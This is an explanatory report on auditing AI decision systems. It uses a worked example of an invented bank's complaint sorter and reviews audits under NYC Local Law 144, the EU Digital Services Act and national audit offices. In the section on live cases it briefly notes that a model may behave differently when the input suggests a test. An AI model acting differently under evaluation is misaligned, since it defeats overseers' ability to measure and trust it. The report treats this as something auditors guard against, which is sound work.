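Every benchmark has faults, but a flawed test can still support a claim that its faults do not affect. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through extensive review before release, yet Buchanan and colleagues later found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. They repaired those tasks and ran 19 AI agents on both versions. The rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. So "agent A is much better than agent B at these tasks" was a reasonable claim even before the repairs.

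But some scores rose by more than 10 points. An audit against a threshold depends on claims such as "the agent completes at least 70% of tasks", which could have been wrong in either version. An auditor also cannot assume that rankings will stay much the same. In the cybersecurity audit, the correlation between the original and standardised rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. Narrowing the claim to a comparison between systems helps only when the faults affect them all in much the same way.

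If a judge is known to err in one direction, its reported rate can support an upper or lower limit on the true rate. The *SARSteer* paper argues that its judge overstates danger, so the true rate of successful attacks is no higher than the reported rate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, that holds unless about 89% or more of the responses are truly unsafe. The reported figure would therefore support the claim that no more than 45% of these responses are unsafe, provided the judge makes similar errors on the responses people did not check.

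At the invented bank, the auditor can ask how many wrong labels would change each finding. The system caught 28 of the 40 messages labeled as discrimination complaints. For measured recall to reach 90%, at least 9 of the 12 it missed would have to be something other than discrimination complaints, which would leave 28 out of 31. The auditor can read all 12 in a few minutes. The fees result is also hard to overturn, since it would drop below 90% only if staff had labeled as something else more than 70 fee complaints that the system also missed.

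Measured recall for fraud is 93%, but it would fall below 90% if 11 missed fraud complaints were mislabeled as other categories. The other four categories contain 1,700 messages, so 11 mislabeled complaints would be easy to overlook. The auditor should spend most of the available label-checking time on those categories.

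## Carrying a test result through an audit, from records to report

The order of these checks matters. Recalculating recall, for instance, is pointless until the auditor knows that the results file belongs to the system customers use. The table follows the invented bank's complaint sorter from management's claim to the audit report, using invented dates and version numbers.

| Step | Records the auditor needs | What the auditor cannot conclude without them |
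|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the assertion and criteria | The dated policy, the category definitions and a claim signed by a named manager | Whether any result is a pass or a breach |
| 2. Match the tested version to the live one | Model version, provider, instructions and settings, from both the test log and the live log | That the score applies to the system customers used |
| 3. Obtain item-level outputs | The raw output for every message, the test-set version, and a register of all runs, including failed and discarded ones | Recall in any category, or that the bank did not pick its best run |
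| 4. Check the labels | The labelling guide, the labellers' names and fresh labels for a sample | That a recorded miss is the system's error |
| 5. Recalculate the metrics | The scorer's code | That the reported figure follows from the outputs |
| 6. Repeat part of the test | The saved messages, instructions and settings, and access to the same model version | Whether a different result is ordinary variation |
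| 7. Test live cases | A log that links each complaint to the system's output and the team that received it | That the system works outside the test |
| 8. Classify exceptions | A list of exceptions with the cause of each and the evidence for it | Whether the labels, the scorer, the system or a control needs fixing |
| 9. Agree remedies | An action plan with an owner and a deadline for each item | That anyone has taken responsibility for the problem |
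| 10. Retest | New messages and a test plan dated before the run | That the remedy worked |
| 11. Report | An index from each sentence of the conclusion to its evidence | Anything that the index does not cover |

Every record also needs a date and the name of the person responsible. Without the name, the auditor has nobody to question and cannot tell whether the tester also built the system.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already advises evaluators to keep most of the technical records, including the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the software. It also recommends tagging every run as debugging, development or final test. These tags help auditors distinguish real debugging runs from runs the team left out because the results were bad, but only if the software recorded the tags before anyone saw the scores.

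### Fixing the claim and the version

The claim "The sorter complies with our policy" is too vague to test. A better version is "Between 16 February and 30 June 2026, the sorter had average recall of at least 90% in each of the five complaint categories."

The wording affects what counts as a misstatement. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines a misstatement as a difference between the reported outcome and the proper measurement under the criteria, and it counts omissions as misstatements. The invented bank's claim of compliance is a misstatement, but its 94.6% figure is not, because the arithmetic is right. Publishing that figure alone could arguably be a misstatement too, if readers needed the results by category to make a decision.

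The claim starts on 16 February because the bank released version 7 of its instructions to the model that day. It had tested version 7 on 3 February. The live log shows version 6 until 15 February, so the test does not provide evidence about complaints that arrived in January. The auditor should take the tested and live version numbers from logs of actual requests.

Matching version numbers may not be enough to show that the bank tested what it uses. The Network warns that a provider can serve a model in a degraded state, for example after compressing it to save money, and that total scores may not reflect this. An auditor can send the same 40 discrimination complaints through the test setup and the live route. If the results differ by much more than repeated runs usually do, the bank has probably tested something other than what it uses.

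The test needs a version number too. If the bank corrects ten labels between two tests but gives both the same name, recall might rise because of the corrections, and the auditor would have no way to know that.

The auditor should also ask which messages the engineers used to adjust the instructions. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adjusting a system on the same data that supplies the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the final test. At the hypothetical bank, that would leave only 8 to 12 discrimination complaints, too few to show compliance even with a perfect score. The guidance also says that absolute numbers matter more than percentages, and a bank that receives thousands of new complaints a month would do better to collect a separate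 test set.

### From raw outputs to a recalculated figure

The item-level file lets the auditor read what the system produced. Researchers at Princeton University give an example from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for AI agents. The transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested, which the final accuracy scores could not have shown.

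For the label check, the auditor could start with the 12 discrimination complaints that the invented bank's system missed. Two complaint handlers from outside the bank would label them again without seeing the old labels or the system's output. Mixing the 12 with about 100 other messages helps keep the handlers from guessing which answer the auditor expects. If both handlers agree that all 12 are discrimination complaints, the misses are genuine.

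The fraud result needs a different check, one that looks for fraud complaints mislabelled as other categories. Eleven of these would be enough to pull the result below 90%. If there were 11 among the 1,700 messages in the other categories, a random sample of about 400 of those messages would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the fraud figure is not due to bad labels.

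The auditor then calculates recall from the raw outputs with separate code and compares the result with the bank's. If the test was run more than once, the auditor also has to know how the scorer combined the runs. "Pass@5", for example, usually means that an item counts as correct if any of five attempts succeeds. Under that rule the bank's discrimination recall is 80%, but the average over the same five runs is 71%.

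The auditor then repeats part of the test. If the auditor's result is much lower than the bank's and the bank did not save its settings, nobody can tell whether the bank's record is false, the model has changed, or the two tests just used different temperature settings.

### Live cases

A fairly run test can still miss faults in the route that real complaints take. The auditor therefore picks complaints from the live log and follows each one from arrival to the team that dealt with it. This can expose software that cuts off long messages, or staff who quietly move complaints to other queues every morning.

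Live cases are less useful for measuring recall in a small category. A random sample of 300 recent messages would contain about six discrimination complaints. The auditor can compare overall accuracy on that sample with the test result, but needs a much larger sample to estimate recall for discrimination complaints.

The Network also notes that a model may behave differently when the input suggests a test. This probably matters little for a complaint sorter, but it is easy to remove words such as "TEST CASE" from the messages and send them through the normal route.

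Methods for checking AI in use are still immature. NIST's (2026) report on monitoring deployed AI, based on three workshops and a literature review, recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. An auditor who tests live cases should describe the method in some detail, because readers cannot assume a standard one.

### The findings at the invented bank

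The auditor lists each mismatch as an exception, with its cause. If a label is wrong, the test needs correcting, while a confirmed miss counts against the system. A run that appears in the supplier's usage records but is missing from the bank's register is also an exception, even if the run went well.

The system missed 12 discrimination complaints in the bank's reported run. These were the eight it missed in every run and four of the nine whose outcomes changed between runs.

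| Subject | Evidence | Finding | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 28 of 40 caught, 70.0% (interval 53.5% to 83.4%) | Fails the policy | Fix and retest |
| Vulnerable customers | 136 of 160, 85.0% (78.5% to 90.1%) | Inconclusive | Test more cases |
| Fraud | 279 of 300, 93.0% (89.5% to 95.6%) | Inconclusive, though it probably complies | Test more cases |
| Fees and service | 97.0% and 96.0%, with both intervals above 90% | Meets the policy | None |
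| Nine discrimination complaints | Outcome changed between five runs | Unstable | Send such cases to staff |
| Release process | The bank released version 7 after a failed test | Weak control | Add a rule that stops release |

Another 2,000 randomly chosen messages should contain about 160 complaints from vulnerable customers and 300 about fraud. If recall stayed the same, this sample would probably be enough to reach a conclusion on both categories. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because adding messages until the answer looks right is another way of picking the best run.

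Until then, the bank would be wise to act as if the vulnerable-customer category had failed. The result is inconclusive, but the best estimate is 85%, which is below the level the policy requires.

The nine unstable complaints need human review, and the bank needs a way to recognise such cases in live traffic. Comparing repeated runs is more dependable than asking the model how confident it is, although it costs more. Princeton University researchers found that most of the AI agents they tested could not distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail. A sorter may be better at this than an agent, but the bank would have to check.

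### A poor result and a weak control

The invented bank's results file already showed recall of 28 out of 40 on 3 February. The bank released version 7 thirteen days later because it had no rule against releasing a version that failed its test. The low recall and the missing rule are separate findings, and fixing one would not fix the other.

| | The bank blocks release after a failed test | The bank has no such rule |
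|---|---|---|
| All categories pass | Good result, sound control | Good result, weak control |
| One category fails | Poor result, but no customer meets the faulty version | Poor result that reaches customers, as at the invented bank |

If an auditor reported only the recall, the engineers might raise it to 95% and close the matter, and the next faulty version would go out in the same way. A new release rule alone would not help customers whose discrimination complaints are in the service queue today.

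The two findings also need different evidence. The auditor tests messages to assess the system. To assess the control, the auditor looks for earlier versions that failed a test and checks what the bank did with them. If no version has ever failed, the rule in the policy document is unused and is weak evidence that the control works. The auditor can then put an artificial failing result through a copy of the release process and see whether anything stops the release.

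### Remedies and the retest

Management chooses the remedies, because an auditor who rewrote the model's instructions would later have to assess their own work. The auditor judges whether the remedies would deal with the cause. The invented bank might give its head of complaints a month to set up staff review of unstable cases, and its head of engineering two months to improve recall. Staff review isn't enough by itself, because it could raise recall only to 80%.

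The bank needs new messages for the retest. Running the 12 missed complaints again would show only that the engineers had fixed those 12, perhaps by copying them into the instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators document and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before they start work on the model. The bank's plan should state how many discrimination complaints the test will include, how many misses are allowed and how many runs there will be.

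A sample of 179 discrimination complaints, with up to 11 misses allowed, would suit this retest. Finding that many discrimination complaints is a lot of work for one category, but it seems justified because mistakes in this category can hide unlawful treatment of customers.

### What one result supports under each kind of engagement

The same results file can lead to very different sentences in a report. The table gives sample wording for the invented bank.

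| Engagement | Sample wording | What the auditor needs besides the results file |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared the system's output with the label for each of the 40 messages labelled as discrimination complaints. They matched for 28 messages and differed for 12." | Agreement on the procedure |
| Limited assurance, fee complaints only | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that recall for fee complaints was below 90% between 16 February and 30 June 2026." | Version records, enquiries and some checks of labels and live cases |
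| Reasonable assurance, the whole claim | "In our opinion, the bank's claim that the sorter complied with its policy is materially misstated. We estimate recall for discrimination complaints at 70% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 83.4%), against a minimum of 90%." | The full set of records, fresh labels and the auditor's own runs |

IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the international standard for agreed-upon procedures, covers non-financial subjects, so an accountant could use it for the sorter. It limits findings to facts that someone else could verify objectively. A procedure that would qualify is "Have two named reviewers label 100 messages using version 3 of the guide, and report how many labels match the bank's." "Check whether the labels are reasonable" would not qualify, because two practitioners could do it differently.

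Readers of such a report must draw their own conclusions. Under the American equivalent, PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the parties who agree the procedures are also responsible for whether they are sufficient. This leaves room for abuse, since the bank could ask an accountant only to recalculate the 94.6%, then show the signed report to a customer. ISRS 4400 offers some protection, because practitioners must refuse procedures they know are inappropriate for the engagement's purpose. If the purpose is to check a rule about every category, recalculating the total is plainly inappropriate. The report must also warn that it may not suit other purposes.

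Limited assurance can involve much less work than reasonable assurance, but the IAASB still requires the result to raise users' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount. At either level, an auditor cannot overlook a problem that has come to their attention, so after seeing 28 out of 40, they cannot give a clean conclusion on the whole claim.

Rejecting the bank's claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One clearly failing category disproves a claim about all five, even if the auditor knows little about the others. A positive opinion would need adequate evidence for every category over the whole period, and a single test on 3 February could not provide that. If the auditor can't get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would be insufficient, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

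The outside complaint handlers count as the practitioner's experts. ISRS 4400 requires the practitioner to evaluate such experts' competence, capabilities and objectivity, and to agree on the scope of their work. IAASB (2026) has also amended the rules on experts in ISAE 3000 for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so an auditor who plans a relabelling exercise for next year should check the new text.

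Agreed-upon procedures are probably the best value for a board that understands recall and wants quick facts. They are a poor choice for a public claim because most readers can't judge whether the procedures were enough.

### Reusing developers' tests in an internal audit

Few internal audit teams could build and run a language-model evaluation from scratch, and ignoring a good one that the developers have already built would be wasteful. Auditors can let the developers operate the software as long as the auditors control the parts that determine the result.

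At the invented bank, the internal auditors could choose the messages and have complaint handlers outside the engineering department label them. The developers would then run the sorter without seeing the labels. The log would go straight to the auditors, who would score it themselves and compare their score with the one from the developers' original test. If the two scores agree, the auditors can rely on more of the developers' work next time.

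Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a similar division of work for public benchmarks, in which impartial third parties would hold back part of the test data so that nobody can train a model on it. An internal audit team could keep its own private set of messages for the same reason. The team would have to replace the messages now and then, because engineers learn something from every set of results they receive.

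Auditors risk their independence when they help create what they later examine. They can point out that a test plan does not call for results by category, but if they write the plan, choose the pass mark or draft the instructions, someone else should do the audit. The Global Internal Audit Standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if the auditor was responsible for the activity being audited within the previous 12 months.

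Auditors who work with the same developers for years may also come to share those developers' assumptions, such as the belief that every complaint fits one category. An occasional review by someone new to the system takes little effort and helps guard against this.

### What published guidance wants in a report

One of the three parts of NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, covers analysis and reporting. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope. The guide is voluntary. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and its list of updates showed no final version by early December.

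The draft also advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety and compliance. A bank would find it hard to publish its transcripts because they contain customers' complaints, but it could give them to an auditor.

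Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says any evaluation report should cover at least the purpose and context of use, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It also says different information should go to the public, trusted bodies and the system's developers. The invented bank could publish recall by category, give its regulator the item-level file, and withhold the retest messages from its own engineers.

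### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for the context that evaluation reports tend to leave out. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the card, the auditors must justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The proposal draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts.

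To see how much of this evaluators already publish, the researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from October 2023 to February 2025. On each subject, a report got 2 points for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none.

| Part of the audit card | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
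| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (selection and pay) | 0.15 |
| All parts | 0.86 |

Only three of the 20 reports included anything about how the auditors were selected or paid, and none covered it comprehensively. Seven mentioned access, but only minimally. Practice varied even within one company, with Google DeepMind's four documents averaging 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication.

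The scores measure how thoroughly the reports describe the work, not how good the work was. A report that admitted having no outside review and justified the decision would get full marks for review. Many of the 20 reports were by developers on their own models, so a reader can guess who funded the work. The low score for integrity is more worrying for the reports by outside evaluators, all of which scored zero.

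The most useful item on the invented bank's card may be the obsolescence criteria, the events that would make the results out of date. The bank could list any change to the model, the instructions or the complaint categories. A reader in October could then tell whether a score from February still applied.

### Logs for continuous audit

Much of the work of collecting facts for an audit card can be automated. In continuous auditing, internal auditors use software to check risks and controls all the time instead of once a year. The auditors depend on what the system's own logs contain.

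*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing website GitHub for calls to 20 software libraries used for purposes such as privacy, fairness and explanation. Of 5,733 calls, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. The projects commonly logged performance measures but did not log fairness metrics, such as differences in results between groups.

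The counts are only a rough guide to priorities, because one project can call a privacy library hundreds of times during a single task. The researchers picked projects that showed some interest in responsible AI, so ordinary projects probably log even less. They proposed a framework of metrics to record and tested it in a survey of practitioners. Only 22 people replied, a response rate of 0.8%, which is too few to show that the framework is practical.

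For the invented bank, a useful log would record each complaint's identifier, the sorter's output, the versions and settings, and any later move to another team. Software could then alert the auditors on the day someone changed the instructions without testing them. The software could not calculate recall from the log alone, so the auditors would still need people to label a random sample of complaints, perhaps every month.

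### Proving a test without showing the data

Some organisations refuse to give auditors the model or the test data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework built on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

The software first turns the calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. The organisation then proves that it knows a secret w for which

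C(x, w) = y

where C is the circuit, x is the public input and y is the public result. The auditor can check the proof without learning w.

For the invented bank, w would contain the model and the customers' messages. The public input x would contain digital fingerprints of both, which the bank handed over before the test, and y would be the result, 28 out of 40. If the bank swapped the model or dropped awkward messages, the fingerprints would no longer match and it could not produce a valid proof.

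Scaramuzza and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently during official tests. A proof about a test would not by itself prevent this. The auditor would also need proofs that live decisions came from the model that was tested.

The proof shows only that the bank did the stated calculation on the stated data, so the auditor still has most of the audit to do. The labels could be wrong, and the messages could all be easy ones. An auditor who cannot see the messages would have difficulty finding out. The researchers describe the proofs as evidence that auditors can use when assessing compliance.

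The other difficulty is the amount of computation the proofs need. The framework's own overhead was small and stable, but its trials used models for tabular data and MobileNet-v2, a compact image-recognition network, all far smaller than a modern language model. The bank also doesn't hold its supplier's model, so the supplier would have to produce the proofs. Running the model on secure hardware or proving only a random sample of its outputs would take less computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs make most sense when an auditor requests them on demand. For most banks, a confidentiality agreement and a supervised room would be simpler.

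### A prototype for the whole engagement

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) covers the process from first interview to final report. Its January 2026 prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a matrix for grading the system, and a report template. At each stage of the system's life, the assessor grades both the process and its outcome on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". This resembles distinguishing a weak control from a poor result.

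The whole system then receives one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, but evidence of best practice is lacking.
4. The system meets best practice.

A grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it makes a refusal to share records visible in the result. The invented bank would probably get the second grade.

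The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private company, a task much like sorting complaints. The company had already retired that system when the researchers interviewed four people about it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three who used the system. They also presented the prototype to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report that the prototype worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system, but that it needs more flexibility and attention to timing.

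This is early evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The prototype's designers also ran both trials, and they based the grading matrix partly on what they learned in the first. The experts judged it after a 10-minute presentation. No one from the communities affected by the housing system was interviewed.

An auditor would also object that the "baseline expectations" come from earlier research and the designers' own experience, so they lack the standing of criteria from a law or a recognised body. Another objection would be that the matrix gives every subject equal weight, so good grades elsewhere could hide a serious failure in one area, much as the bank's total hid its discrimination complaints.

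Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a check of outcomes, usually after deployment, and "assurance" for something broader and more constructive, whereas accountants treat an audit as one kind of assurance engagement.

The four proposals deal with different parts of the workflow, so an organisation can combine them.

| Proposal | What it adds | What the auditor still has to establish | Evidence so far |
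|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cards (Staufer and colleagues) | Context, including access, pay and expiry | Whether the statements on the card are true | A review of 20 reports, 10 interviews |
| Logging (Foalem and colleagues) | A running record of versions and metrics | Correct labels | 85 projects, 22 survey replies |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | Proof that a stated model produced a stated result | Whether the test was a good one | Technical trials on small models |
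| Assurance prototype (Kim and colleagues) | Interviews, grades and a report format | Suitable criteria | Two trials, six expert interviews |

The invented bank should start with logging, because it cannot recreate a missing log later. An audit card would take perhaps a day to fill in once the logs exist. The interview questions could help its internal auditors find out why nobody stopped the release in February.

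## What completed audits of decision systems show

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Researchers have collected the published results. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

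### How the impact ratio works

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The impact ratio for women is

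0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the department's worked examples, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching the law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

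The law doesn't require any measure of accuracy either. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in the first example are qualified. The tool could advance 50 unqualified men and 40 unqualified women, and the ratio would still be 0.8 even though its recall for qualified applicants was zero. The law also doesn't require repeated runs, so a second run could advance a completely different 50 men and 40 women without changing the ratio.

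The rule doesn't require a confidence interval, although the uncertainty can be large. With 100 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 1.09. In the department's example, a résumé-screening tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Those 17 women also make up less than 2% of the applicants, so the rule would let the auditor leave out their ratio, the only one of the example's 14 ratios for combinations of sex and race that falls below 0.8. The auditor would still have to justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

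### What employers published, and what they didn't

In autumn 2023, 155 students carried out the first systematic search for audit reports on employers' websites, looking as a job seeker might and spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audit reports posted by 18 of the 391 employers and notices to candidates posted by 13 (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

Those figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. A missing report can mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or kept its audit private. An outsider therefore cannot tell compliance from non-compliance, which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

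After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. The most likely explanation seems to be that employers mostly published good results, though the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot prove this. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several reported clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. Employers have a clear motive to withhold low ratios, which could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

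Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study's figure of nine out of 386 is a share of individual ratios, not audits, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Reports in that study contained about 30 ratios on average, so a small share of low ratios could still affect many audits.

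Auditors normally calculate the ratios from historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, and may combine records from several employers. The rule allows test data when there is too little historical data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of that data was useless as evidence. Some auditors used a random-number function to generate scores for fake applicants. With enough fake applicants, random scores produce a ratio near 1 for every group, whatever the real tool does. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

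The reports also omitted much of what an auditor needs to match a result to a system. The date of the tool's first use was missing for 86% of the audits, although the law requires it, and the job was missing for 62%. Gerchick and colleagues struggled to interpret differences between the 2023 and 2024 audits of the same tool because there was no version number to show whether the tool had changed. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that posted it, because employers could rely partly on other employers' data.

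### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. In several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. The rule requires auditors to publish the number of these applicants but excludes them from the calculations.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, the tool selects s of them, and x other applicants have no recorded race or sex. If all x belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie in this range:

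s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool selected none of the x applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. In the department's résumé-screening example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants have no recorded sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected none of them, Black applicants' true selection rate would be 170 / 640, or 26.6%, and the impact ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.27.

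On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could check might actually have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures describe what is possible and don't estimate how many tools discriminate, but they show that an auditor shouldn't give a clean result when most of the data is missing. One auditor nevertheless wrote that tools had "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

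### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff assessed enforcement against the law's requirements and the enforcing department's own procedures. They interviewed officials, read policies, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and repeated one of the department's reviews.

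That review covered 32 companies that had posted bias audits. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. These potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. This is a good example of reperformance, and it required only a more careful reading of public documents, not access to any company's software. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

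Nobody has confirmed that the 17 problems are violations. The sample is also unusual, because researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed the 32 companies as having published audits. The lists omitted companies that had published nothing, and these may well include the worst offenders.

The test calls were a direct test of a live sorting process. The callers raised issues about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that handles them. In the terms used for the invented bank's sorter, the hotline had a recall of 25% for this category. A small number of calls would be enough to support that finding. If the auditors had made only 20, for instance, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 49%, which is poor even at the top. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law,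 according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits.)

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misrouted. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review bias audits more closely, and seek demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

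The sources disagree about whether the law let the department act on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the department had no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's view seems more authoritative because it came after two years of enforcement and interviews with the officials involved.

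WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Even if the department enforces the law much more strictly, employers will still only have to publish impact ratios.

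### Yearly audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors judge them against the Act's duties, such as giving reasons for removing a post, handling complaints and assessing the risks the service creates for society. The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. Under these rules, auditors may also use measurements and experiments on algorithms as tests.

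The Act requires platforms to include in their transparency reports indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation, broken down by official EU language. The Act does not itself require a breakdown by type of content, such as harassment or fraud. The audit report must contain the auditor's methods, main findings and opinion, but it need not include the error rates. The first audit reports, published in late 2024, gave conclusions on individual duties. A reader who wanted to know how often automated moderation made mistakes in Polish had to look at the platform's own figures.

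An auditor can therefore reach a positive conclusion on the reporting duty by checking that the platform calculated and published its indicators properly, even if the indicators are weak. For example, some platforms measure errors by counting the automated removals that they reverse after an appeal. Suppose a platform's software removes 10,000 posts, users appeal against 1,000 of the removals, and moderators restore 300 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 3%. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the true rate would be 30%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the software failed to remove, so an audit that confirmed the 3% would provide no evidence about recall.

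To measure recall, the auditor would need a random sample that includes posts the software left up, and people who can label them in each language. A claim of 90% recall requires at least 29 true cases, so testing ten types of content in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take at least 6,960 harmful posts. An auditor with a limited budget could start with the languages in which the platform has the fewest moderators, since errors there may have gone unnoticed.

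The Act also lets platforms remove some information from the public version of an audit report, including trade secrets and details that could weaken the service's security. Regulators receive the full version. The omissions can be reasonable, because a precise description of how a filter works would help people evade it. But error rates by language would rarely reveal such details.

### Public auditors and government algorithms

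National audit offices can examine government systems without the agency's consent, and the agency doesn't choose its auditor. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies. Its framework, published the year before, covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as access rights, and included ethical questions in each area. Three algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six did not, which exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over performance.

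The Court worked mainly from the agencies' documents and explanations, so "meets the basic requirements" is a finding about controls, not a measure of how likely an algorithm is to mishandle a citizen's case.

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first published shared guidance on auditing machine learning in 2020. The guidance covers project management, data, and the model's development, use and fairness to different groups. Its methods range from reading documentation and inspecting code to reproducing parts of the training and testing. An auditor who uses the more demanding methods would get evidence about performance as well as controls, but would need the agency's data and code, and colleagues who can work with both.

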